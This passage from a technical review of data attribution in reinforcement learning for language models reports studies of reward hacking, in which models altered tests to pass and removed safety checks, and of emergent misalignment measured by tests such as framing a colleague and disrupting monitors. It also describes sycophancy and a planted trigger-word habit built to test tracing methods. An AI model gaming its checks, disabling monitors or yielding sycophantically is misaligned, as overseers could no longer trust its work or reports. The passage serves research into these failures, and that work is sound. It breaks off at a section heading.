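The symmetry of gradient inner products gives a better reason to use reward curves than resemblance does. If training on the other prompts raises the reward on prompt A, then training on A should raise the average reward on the others, at least for plain policy gradients and small steps. But this argument favours prompts whose rewards rise, while LIM favours those whose rewards stay near the average. In the earlier worked example, LIM gave a higher score to a prompt on which the model made no progress than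 to one that it went from never solving to always solving. The argument also weakens over a long training run, because the gradients change as the model does.

### When the model writes its own data

Removing a prompt also changes the rollouts the model later generates for other prompts. Suppose that training on a geometry prompt makes the model slightly more likely to introduce coordinates, which occasionally helps with a hard algebra prompt. Without the geometry prompt, a group of eight rollouts for the algebra prompt might contain no correct answers instead of one. The group then provides no training signal, so the model misses an update and the next batch starts from a different model.

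Liu and colleagues call the change in the starting point of later updates the optimisation effect, and the change in the data that the model generates the sampling effect. Their estimator, RL-IF, follows both without retraining:

1. It computes how far the parameters would have shifted at once if the sample had been missing. This is the sample's gradient times the learning rate, divided by the batch size.
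2. For each later update, it computes how the shift would have changed that update. This depends on the curvature of the training objective, which determines whether a small difference in parameters shrinks or grows.
3. For each later round of data collection, it estimates how much more or less probable the shift makes each recorded sample, and changes that sample's weight in the update accordingly. This stands in for drawing new data.
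4. At the end, it takes the inner product of the remaining shift and the gradient of the chosen outcome.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, removing a sample shifts it by 0.0100, and each later update shrinks the shift by 10%. After ten updates, 0.0035 remains. If the changed data add back 2% of the current shift at each update, 0.0043 remains. In this example, ignoring this sampling effect would underestimate the final shift by about a fifth.

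Liu and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining on simulated control tasks. In Ant and HalfCheetah, where the model controls a walking robot, the effect of a single sample was too small to measure, so they removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples. For each subset, they retrained 32 times with newly collected data and compared the average change with the sum of the subset's scores. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, they measured the effect of removing individual samples. The table gives the correlation between estimated and measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

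| Estimate | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product at the time of the update | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| With the optimisation effect | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| With the optimisation and sampling effects | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

Tracking the shift through later updates improved the estimates for the robots, but including the sampling effect made no visible difference. In FrozenLake, including the sampling effect gave the best average, although the other two estimates have standard errors of about 0.16. Liu and colleagues measured a much higher learning rate and a flatter training objective in FrozenLake, which in their theory makes the sampling effect more important.

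Even the best correlations for the robots are low. Adding up scores also assumes that samples contribute independently, which is false for interchangeable prompts. If A, B and C each had a score of 10, the sum would predict a loss of 10 points from removing one and 20 from removing two, but the true loss is zero in both cases.

Delayed effects can change the sign of a value as well as its size. In LunarLander, where the model lands a simulated spacecraft, Liu and colleagues show two samples that look harmful at first but help several rounds later. Someone filtering samples by an estimate based only on the next update would delete both.

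The sampling effect may not be equally small in RLVR. The tests in the table covered two rounds of data collection, whereas RLVR runs last hundreds of steps and return to the same prompt many times. The tests also used PPO on control tasks and valued single uses of a sample. Liu and colleagues applied their method to a language model, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, but there they used the scores to filter data to reduce toxic text and did not check them against retraining.

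Effects over long training runs are hard to estimate even with fixed data, and in RLVR the data also changes as the model does. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with the results of retraining in supervised learning. Most formulas assume plain gradient steps, but language models usually train with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter and carries over momentum from earlier steps. For Llama 3.2-1B at a low learning rate, a formula that matched AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.33 to 0.67, but at a learning rate twelve times as high, it raised it only from 0.16 to 0.28. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to treating each change as small and linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of later updates.

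### Selecting prompts for a named outcome

Some selection methods do specify what they want to improve. Zhu and colleagues choose prompts whose gradients point in the same direction as the gradient of a validation set, a small collection of problems that represents the target. Their method, CROPI, works in phases:

1. Before training, the starting model writes rollouts for about 47,000 mathematics problems. The algorithm drops problems on which all the rollouts are correct or all are wrong, because they have no gradient. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this leaves about 19,000.
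2. At the start of each phase, it uses the old rollouts to estimate every remaining prompt's gradient for the current model. It corrects for how much more or less probable the current model makes each token.
3. It compresses each gradient by keeping a random 1% of its entries and projecting them onto a much shorter list of numbers.
4. It ranks the prompts by the angle between their gradient and the average gradient of up to 100 validation problems from each target test.
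5. The model trains on the top tenth for 100 or 200 steps, and the next phase begins with new scores.

Reusing old rollouts saves a lot of time. In one test on the 1.5B model, generating a batch of new rollouts took 320 seconds, while computing gradients for a batch took 36.

The selected prompts do depend on the validation problems. When those came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 71 of the 100 highest-ranked prompts at the start came from the GSM8K training set, and by step 800, 99 did. A variance score would have given the same ranking for every set of validation problems.

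Because a first-order score favors prompts close to the target, it can also favor redundant ones. Three interchangeable prompts have similar gradients, so all three rank high, even if one would be enough. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found the top 100 prompts less varied than a random selection. Recomputing the scores helps, because the gradients of the prompts and the validation set change once the model has learned what the prompts have in common. When there are several target tests, CROPI adds up the reciprocals of a prompt's ranks. A prompt that ranks 1st for one test and 1,000th for another scores 1.001, while a prompt that ranks 10th for both scores only 0.2.

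The approximations lose much of the fine ranking. Zhu and colleagues compared gradients from old and new rollouts on 50 problems. For 40 of them, the cosine between the two gradients was above 0.6, so the directions broadly agreed. They then used each set of gradients to rank every problem's closest matches among the 50. The top tenth of matches overlapped by only 28.8%, compared with about 10% by chance. These cases were also favourable, because both the starting model and the current one got some rollouts right and some wrong on every problem. The scores can probably separate clearly helpful prompts from clearly unhelpful ones, but a prompt's exact rank is unreliable.

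The next table compares several ways of choosing a tenth of the data for the 1.5B model, using average accuracy on the two target tests.

| Training data | When scored | Step 500 (%) | Step 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | – | 68.04 | 69.42 |
| Random tenth | new draw each phase | 67.29 | 68.04 |
| Highest p(1−p) | once | 68.31 | 69.07 |
| Solve rate neither 0 nor 1 | once | 68.35 | 69.26 |
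| Highest influence | once | 68.56 | 68.70 |
| Highest influence (CROPI) | each phase | 69.49 | 70.26 |

When Zhu and colleagues scored the prompts only once, influence on a chosen outcome had a tiny lead over p(1−p) at step 500 but had fallen behind by step 1,000. Influence did best when they updated it during training, but they didn't test p(1−p) with the same updates. It is therefore unclear how much of CROPI's lead comes from the direction of the gradients and how much from using current information about the model.

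The prompts the method selected do suggest that direction matters. With MATH problems as the target, the model's solve rate on the top 100 prompts rose from 0.75 at the start to 0.87 later in training. At 0.87, p(1−p) is 0.11, less than half its maximum, so a variance score would have ranked these prompts well below those the model solved half the time.

Zhu and colleagues also measured accuracy on benchmarks they had not used as targets, and those results are harder to reconcile with a purely directional explanation. The table shows CROPI's lead over training on all prompts at the end of the main runs.

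| Model | Target tests (points) | Other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +0.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.8 | −0.1 |

If the gains came from steering the model towards the target, they should be largest on the target tests. For two of the three models, they were larger on other tests. Some of those tests are small, such as AMC with 40 problems, so chance may explain the pattern. All the tests also cover mathematics, and a prompt that helps with one may help with the rest.

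Even counting the time spent selecting data, CROPI still reached 70% accuracy on the target tests about 2.2 times as fast as ordinary GRPO. Selection took 1.2 hours per phase on the 1.5B model, compared with 5.2 hours of training. These timings leave out generating the rollouts before training. In runs of up to 2,000 steps, CROPI's accuracy peaked at 71.1%, against 70.2% for ordinary GRPO.

None of these experiments removes a high-influence prompt and trains again. They show that sets chosen by influence can train a model well, but not that each prompt had the effect its score predicts. *GradAlign*, which also ranks prompts by alignment with a validation set, notes that earlier work had mostly used such methods for supervised training, where the data do not change with the model.

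The same idea can be used to score individual rollouts. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) discard rollouts whose gradients point away from the gradients of worked solutions that people prefer. They report better results than ordinary PPO in most comparisons. Unlike a prompt's solve rate, such a score can distinguish a sound solution from a lucky one to the same prompt.

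### The case for simple scores

These scores are mainly meant to save computation, and a score can be a useful predictor without estimating a cause. A falling barometer helps to forecast a storm without causing it. If training on the highest-ranked prompts works, someone with a limited budget may not care why it works.

Simple scores also take little compute, whereas CROPI computes and compresses a gradient for thousands of prompts in every phase. In the comparison where each rule was applied only once, the extra computation brought no lasting benefit.

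Even weak causal estimates can be useful for selecting training data. Liu and colleagues used RL-IF, without the sampling effect, to remove the most harmful samples from short stretches of training, then repeated each stretch without them. Across six control tasks, this reduced the number of rollouts needed to match ordinary PPO by an average of 42.8%. In the two robot tasks, the RL-IF estimates had correlated at only about 0.2 with the measured effects. Filtering can tolerate errors on individual samples if the estimates are right often enough on average, but explaining a particular gain requires a correct estimate for the particular prompt.

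The defence has a limit, because selecting data is itself an intervention. A prompt's score may stop being predictive once it is used for selection, because it came from a run that included all the other prompts. For example, a prompt whose solve rate went from 0 to 1 may have become solvable only through training on its neighbours. If the selection drops those neighbours, the model may never solve the prompt, and its groups will then never carry a signal. Only a new run on the selected prompts can show whether the prediction still holds. The right test for these scores is therefore to compare that run with one on a random set of the same size, which doesn't require any claim about causes.

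To test whether prompts caused a gain, removing whole groups of similar prompts is more promising than removing one at a time. Removing a single prompt will usually show nothing, because the others can replace it and any remaining effect is lost in the noise. With A, B and C, deleting any one or two changes nothing, while deleting all three removes the entire 30 points. For RLVR, one could remove every prompt that rewards a certain skill, retrain with several seeds, and compare the results with runs that remove an equally large random group. The new runs have to generate their own rollouts, since reusing the old ones would leave out the sampling effect. The groups are easier to form for a behaviour that researchers have planted, because they know which prompts reward it.

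## Does training on a few prompts change a model's dispositions?

Besides accuracy, Wang and colleagues tracked how often the model in their single-prompt runs went back over its work. They noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often uses the words "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate" when it does this, so they counted these words in its answers to the six mathematics tests. The untrained model already used them occasionally. The count rose in the runs on the wind problem and the circle problem, mostly after about step 1,250, but fell slightly in the run on the pool of 1,209 problems.

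The three runs used the same model, reward rule and number of steps, so the difference comes from either the prompts or chance. It is less clear that the model became more disposed to check its work.

### What the word count measures

Counting the three words is an unreliable way to measure checking, because a model can write "let me recheck" and then repeat the same line, or check a root by substituting it back into the equation without using any of the words. The count also covers only mathematics, but a disposition to check one's work should show up in other subjects too.

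Longer answers are another possible explanation. Suppose a model writes one of these words once in every 10,000 tokens, whatever it is working on. About 6% of its 600-token answers will contain one, and about 11% of its 1,200-token answers, even though the rate per token is the same. Wang and colleagues note that the count of these words rose and fell with response length. However, they plot the length of answers to training prompts but count the words in answers to test problems, so the two curves cannot be combined into a rate. A rate per token could also overcorrect for length, because checking an answer makes it longer.

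The output also became more random late in the single-prompt runs, which might explain some of the rare words but is unlikely to explain all of them. On three of the six tests, including the two largest, the model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling could not have added the words there.

Most of the gain in accuracy came before the new habit developed. The wind run made almost nine tenths of its gain on MATH500 in the first 60 steps, more than a thousand steps before the increase in checking words.

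Total training time cannot explain the difference between the runs, but repetition might, since a single problem receives far more attempts than any one problem in the pool. Two unrelated problems had the same effect, which suggests that repetition mattered more than content. Once the model has mastered its only prompt, the bonus for varied output may push it towards longer and more varied answers, some of which contain checking words. Wang and colleagues also trained on the wind problem without the bonus, and counting the checking words in that model's test answers would test this explanation.

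A more direct measure would be to give the model half-finished solutions, some with a planted error, and record how often it corrects the error and how often it wrongly changes a correct step.

### Abstaining from questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied a different disposition, admitting that one doesn't know, in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 DeepScaleR problems and told the models in every question to answer "I don't know" if they did not know. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as one that asks how many words a speech should contain without saying how long it should last.

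Ordinary training made the models less likely to abstain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the requested "I don't know" on 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and on 8% afterwards. The other three models showed the same trend.

This is unsurprising given the reward rule, under which a correct answer earned 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earned 0. Guessing therefore never earns less on average than abstaining, however unsure the model is. For example, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while abstaining earns 0.

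Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable word problems (%) | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions (%) | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
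| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

For three of the models, the mixture changed the tendency to abstain far more than it changed accuracy. The effect carried over from mathematics to factual questions. A comparison based only on accuracy would have shown a loss of 2 to 4 points and missed the larger change.

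A few prompts were not enough, though, since replacing even 1% of the problems, or about 400, made little difference. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 30% of them replaced, at which point it abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions. All four models started with similarly low abstention rates, so the starting rate does not obviously explain why this one needed more. With half the problems unanswerable, accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

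Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty. The factual questions do not establish this, because all 1,032 of them were unanswerable. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would have scored 100% on them. Adding a matching set of answerable factual questions would show whether the models can tell the two kinds apart. The measure also counts only the exact phrase in the answer box, so a remark that the problem has infinitely many solutions does not count.

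Some of the lost accuracy may come from faulty prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers found that only 87% of a sample were unanswerable. Training therefore sometimes rewarded the model for giving up on a problem it could have solved.

Problems that reward answering and problems that reward abstaining would get the same variance score if the model earned the reward equally often on both.

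RL can also change whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is different from abstaining. Microsoft (2026) reports that training with GRPO and a changed reward, on one prompt or a set of prompts, can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

### Rewarding wrong answers

A narrow reward can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to behave badly on one narrow task starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

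That was supervised training, which shows the model thousands of bad responses. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested whether a reward alone could have the same effect. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, on requests for code or for health, legal or car-maintenance advice. A second language model rewarded accurate responses in one set of runs and inaccurate responses in the other. They then asked the trained models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

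Rewarding inaccurate responses produced significant misalignment in many of the domains, and the misalignment grew as training continued. It was stronger in a version of o3-mini trained without safety data, but safety training had made no meaningful difference in supervised training of GPT-4o. Some of the models trained on inaccurate responses also referred to a different persona in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy".

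Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because it generates its own training data. If the model already writes some malicious responses, the reward can reinforce them. They also point out that a reward is a single number, which contains far less information than a written response. If so little information can make a model generally misaligned, the model probably already contained a representation of misalignment. This resembles the explanation that single-prompt training works by bringing out an ability the model already had.

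*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) offers a reason why the change spreads. A model can learn to behave badly only on the narrow task, and did so when training included a KL penalty, but general misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbance. This explanation may not hold for reinforcement learning.

These experiments are borderline cases of RLVR, because a language model judged the responses and the misaligned models received rewards for being wrong on purpose. An ordinary RLVR run is more likely to reward bad behaviour by accident, when the model fools the checker.

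### Rewarding a trick the checker misses

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task. In programming, a model may alter the tests instead of writing code that passes them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained on the same kinds of programming task. One copy was trained with a checker that did not detect altered tests, and by the end of training it cheated on around 80% of tasks. The other copy had a stricter checker and almost never attempted to cheat.

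Both copies scored 0% on the 44 questions about malicious intent, but the cheating model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task. Both tendencies grew during training with the weak checker and declined with the strict one. The cheating model did no worse than the other on questions about events it could not know about.

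The comparison is clean because the two copies differ only in the checker. It also shows that the answer depends on which disposition one measures, since cheating would have seemed to have no wider effect if one had looked only at the 44 questions.

Anthropic reported a broader change in November 2025. Models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments became misaligned on unrelated tests (MacDiarmid et al., *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). The models and environments are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

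Like Anthropic, they told the models about the tricks in one of two ways:

1. In the prompted version, the instructions describe the tricks and tell the model not to use them.
2. In the document version, the model first trains on about 70,000 artificial articles and papers that describe the tricks. The instructions then say nothing about them.

The researchers next trained the models on competitive programming problems with a checker that three tricks could fool. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way but blocked the tricks. They measured misalignment as the average rate over six tests.

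All four models learned to cheat in the prompted version, but only the two Olmo models did in the document version. The table shows their results, with two seeds each.

| Model | Average of six tests (%) | Frame Colleague test (%) | Monitor Disruption test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, seed 1 | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo-7B, seed 2 | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo-32B, seed 1 | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo-32B, seed 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

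The first Olmo-7B run had the highest score, but 10.8 of its 12.8 points come from its 65% on Frame Colleague, so it shows a strong tendency in one situation rather than a general change of character. The comparison copies of Olmo-7B also became slightly more misaligned, which makes that model's increase less certain. Olmo-32B's increase over its comparison copies was significant. Supervised training on insecure code had raised Olmo-32B's average by only about 4 points, so a score of around 6% is not small for this model.

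In the prompted version, the highest average was 6.4%, and GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompted instructions, the 120B model became significantly less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models cheated consistently but did not consistently become misaligned.

Golechha and colleagues removed easy programming problems to make training more efficient, which may have encouraged cheating. Suppose that one of eight rollouts uses a trick that always works and the other seven are honest attempts. On a hard problem where all seven fail, the trick has an advantage of +2.65. On an easy problem where all seven succeed, every rollout gets the same reward, so the trick's advantage is zero. Choosing hard prompts could therefore strengthen cheating when the checker can be fooled, even though the prompts contain nothing dishonest.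 The experiment did not vary difficulty, so it did not test this prediction.

### What the model learned beforehand

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. According to Nautiyal, a 2026 study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can amplify emergent misalignment from harmless rewards, but the model could learn the behaviour through GRPO only after supervised training on roughly 100 examples. Nautiyal's own experiment, which planted a habit of answering one nonsense word with another, likewise needed 200 steps of supervised training on ten examples.

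His training run generated about 16,000 rollouts. If the untrained model had produced the second nonsense word in one out of every 100,000 rollouts, the word would have had an 85% chance of never appearing in the run. A reward for the word would then have had nothing to reinforce. The supervised examples made the behaviour common enough for the reward to reinforce it.

This complicates the claim that a harmless reward caused the misalignment. The reward may have been necessary for the behaviour to become as strong as it did, but so were the supervised examples. Comparing the final model with the untrained model measures the combined effect of both, not the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Isolating the reward's effect requires a comparison with a model that received the same supervised training but no reward for the behaviour.

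According to Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic found that training on artificial documents alone did not increase misalignment. Among the open models, however, Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B both became significantly more misaligned after this training, before any reinforcement learning, while the two smaller models did not. Part of Olmo-32B's final score may therefore come from training on documents about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it. The copies trained with the tricks blocked help separate these effects because they were trained on the same documents.

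Supervised training can also reverse such a change quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and removed the misalignment completely by training it on 200 harmless examples. A small dataset can evidently change a disposition substantially, at least when it contains the responses the model should imitate, which an RLVR prompt does not.

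### Which causes the experiments varied

The prompts, the reward rule, the starting model and the length of training can all change a disposition. The table lists what differed between the runs in each experiment.

| Experiment | Prompts | Reward rule | Starting model | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking words | One problem or 1,209 | Same | Same | Same |
| Abstention | 0 to 50% unanswerable | Changed with the prompts | Four models | Followed during each run |
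| o3-mini, advice and code | Four domains | Rewarded accuracy or inaccuracy | With or without safety training | Stopped before answers became incoherent |
| o3-mini, cheating | Same kinds of task | Weak or strict checker | Same | Same |
| Open models, cheating | With or without a description of the tricks | Tricks worked or failed | Four models, with or without documents | Stopped soon after cheating peaked |

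The evidence is strongest that the reward rule affects a model's dispositions. Both o3-mini experiments changed the rule but kept the tasks the same, and behaviour changed well beyond those tasks. The starting model also clearly matters, since the same procedure affected some models strongly and others hardly at all.

The evidence that the content of individual prompts matters is much weaker. Only the experiment on checking words changed the problems while keeping everything else fixed, and it compared one problem repeated many times with a large pool. A better test would train on a different single problem in each run, for the same length of time, and measure the same disposition. Golechha and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of a prompt's wording by training Olmo-7B with six versions of the instructions, some allowing cheating and others forbidding it. The model learned to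 cheat with all six, and learned fastest when the instructions encouraged it, but the effect on misalignment was unclear.

The effects of prompts and reward rules may be inseparable even in principle. Unanswerable problems would have taught the models nothing under the original rule, because no response could earn a reward. Similarly, a reward for abstaining on unanswerable problems would have no effect if the training set contained none. The reference answer also belongs to both the prompt and the rule, as in the experiment that paired the wind problem with the wrong answer 4.

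An experiment with four conditions could measure how unanswerable problems and a reward for abstaining interact. Researchers could train copies of the same model on two sets of problems, one entirely answerable and one with a tenth unanswerable, with "I don't know" earning either 0 or 0.3 on every problem. When it earns 0.3, abstaining earns more reward on average than guessing whenever the model's chance of being right is below 30%, so even the answerable set could teach the model to admit uncertainty. Tests would have to include answerable and unanswerable questions from several subjects.

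Each condition would need several seeds, because dispositions can vary widely between runs with the same settings. At the end of three such runs in Nautiyal's experiment, the planted habit appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

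## Can prompt values trace a disposition to its source?

To test whether a method can trace a disposition to its training data, researchers need a disposition with a known cause. Nautiyal planted the nonsense-word habit for this purpose. He also released BehaviorTrace, a set of programs that checks whether a tracing method finds the rollouts that caused the habit. None of the methods he tested found them reliably, although removing such rollouts weakened the habit in a closely matched experiment.

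### A habit with a known cause

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was first trained on ten supervised examples that paired the word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with four groups of four rollouts per step. During the first 200 steps, a random draw made half of all rollouts eligible for a bonus of 8, which they received if they contained QZXBT. The rollouts that received the bonus are the known cause of the disposition, so a good tracing method should rank them above the rest.

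Nautiyal had confirmed the cause in an earlier version of the experiment, which applied the bonus throughout training. Retraining without the bonus rollouts lowered the share of test prompts on which the model gave the response by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts, chosen at random, had no effect on any seed.

This is good evidence of a cause, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The test has only 20 prompts, so the three drops amount to seven, three and six prompts, and a 95% interval for the average drop is about 1 to 53 points. The runs also predate the checks that detected a training run silently resuming from an interrupted one. On the first seed, the model still gave the response to 65% of the test prompts after the removal, because the supervised examples had already taught it part of the habit.

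### A ranking that ignores the behaviour

The tracing methods compute the gradient direction that would make QZXBT more probable, then rank the training rollouts by how closely each one's gradient matches that direction. As a control, Nautiyal ranked the rollouts by gradient length alone, which requires no information about the habit. Each method selects as many top-ranked rollouts as there were bonuses, and the table shows the percentage of those rollouts that had received the bonus.

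| Ranking | Seed 0 (%) | Seed 1 (%) | Seed 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the habit | 40.4 | 39.2 | 42.1 |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Random | 8.7 | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| Random, from the first 200 steps only | 47.5 | 47.6 | 44.3 |

Gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and it beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds. Without this control, 40% against a chance level of 9% would have looked like successful tracing. Picking at random from the first 200 steps would have done better than any of the methods, so the methods had mostly detected when the bonus was available.

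Gradient size works so well here because, in GRPO, a group changes the model only if its rewards differ. About 47% of the rollouts in the first 200 steps received the bonus, and only half were eligible, so nearly all rollouts must have contained QZXBT. If all four rollouts in a group contain it and each has an even chance of being eligible, the bonus makes their rewards differ in 87.5% of groups. The bonus therefore produced large gradients, which a method could find without any information about what the bonus rewarded.

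Variance scores have the same weakness, because they measure size but not direction. In this experiment, the planted reward caused most of the variance, so a variance score would probably have identified the right steps. In an ordinary run, the variance comes from whether answers are correct, so the score would not be especially likely to find the source of flattery or rechecking. This is an inference from the experiment, since Nautiyal scored steps and rollouts, not prompts.

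Dividing by gradient length does not always help. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how each of 200 supervised examples affected a 3-billion-parameter model's tendency to refuse requests. Dividing by gradient length nearly reversed the examples' ranking, with a correlation of −0.80 between the two versions. It also reversed the expected order of harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer, so they kept gradient length in the score. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected something other than what they were meant to teach raised accuracy by up to 4.5 points.

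### Scoring individual rollouts

Nautiyal stored one gradient for all sixteen rollouts in a step, so the step-level test could not have produced much better results. He therefore also computed gradients for individual rollouts. The training logs did not contain the rollouts' text, so he generated new rollouts from the model saved at step 100 and tested whether a score ranked those with QZXBT above those without it.

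By then, 82 to 93% of responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual for the model. A simple measure of the probability the model assigned to its own text did at least as well as the gradient methods. Nautiyal corrected for this and again compared the gradient's direction with its size. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Score after the correction | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
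|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Direction and size each worked on two seeds, but both worked only on seed 2. When Nautiyal generated another batch of rollouts from the seed 1 model, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. A study with one seed and one batch could therefore have reported either success or failure.

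The only signal that held on all three seeds came from the gradient of the word's own tokens. Its cosine with the target direction was 0.11 to 0.30 when Nautiyal built the target from real responses containing the word, but near zero or negative with an artificial target that put the word at the start of a reply. In the gradient of a whole response, the many other tokens obscure the word's few. A prompt score is coarser still, because it combines many whole responses. Averaging might reduce the noise between batches or obscure the signal further.

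BehaviorTrace, by a single independent researcher, covers one small model and one artificial word. A text search would find nearly all the relevant rollouts, so nobody needs attribution for this habit. Flattery and overconfidence have no marker word to search for, so attribution would be more useful for them but probably harder. The failure is still informative because the cause was unusually simple.

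### Concentrated and diffuse causes

Nautiyal deliberately concentrated the cause in a known set of rollouts, but real dispositions may come from many training items that each contribute a little. Suppose training on 1,000 prompts raises a tendency by 20 points. If 20 of the prompts contribute one point each, removing those 20 eliminates the whole increase, while removing 20 at random reduces it by 0.4 points on average. If all 1,000 contribute equally, removing any 20 reduces it by 0.4 points, so no ranking can do better than random selection.

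Two studies of direct preference optimisation (DPO) show both patterns. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Both studies used 7-billion-parameter models from the OLMo family, whose developers publish the training data.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that DPO had made OLMo 2 more likely to comply with harmful requests when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. They traced this behaviour in four steps:

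1. They collected 150 prompts that triggered it, each with a harmful response from the model after DPO and a harmless one from the model before DPO.
2. They ran both responses through the earlier model and subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless response from that of the harmful one. The average of these differences represents the behaviour.
3. For each of the 378,341 training pairs, they subtracted the hidden state of the rejected response from that of the chosen one.
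4. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference pointed in the direction of the behaviour.

They then removed the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO training. The harmful response rate fell from 7.6% to 2.9%, compared with 6.7% after removing 30,000 random pairs. Accuracy on school word problems stayed at about 73%. Many of the top-ranked pairs contained harmful requests for which the dataset preferred the response that complied.

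The confidence intervals in this study account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave harmful response rates of 6.8%, 8.2% and 6.7%, which suggests that retraining alone can shift the rate by about a percentage point. The targeted removal had a much larger effect.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) applied the same method to sycophancy in OLMo 3. The test measures how often the model switches to a wrong answer after a user objects to its correct answer to a factual question. The table compares the two cases.

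| | Harmful compliance | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before DPO | near 0% | 12% |
| Rate after DPO | 7.6% | 32% |
| Training pairs | 378,341 | about 260,000 |
| Top-ranked pairs removed | 30,000 | up to 60,000 |
| Rate after removal | 2.9% | not reduced |

The ranking behind a failed filter may have been wrong, so the failure does not prove that the cause is diffuse. Blank and colleagues have better evidence from runs on random subsets of the data. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy, so more than 70% of the dataset was not needed to produce it. Another selection method picked the 25,000 pairs that should encourage sycophancy most, but with OLMo 3's own training settings they had no more effect than 25,000 random ones.

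The pairs also contained almost nothing that looked like the behaviour. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations. The user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, and the model did not give in on a correct answer in any of them. Chosen responses agreed with the user no more often than rejected ones.

Although no single pair of responses mattered much, the cause was identifiable at the level of the whole dataset, in the choice of models that wrote the responses. In half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every chosen response, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the difference in sycophancy between the two models accounted for about three quarters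 of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy.

### When the source lies in earlier training

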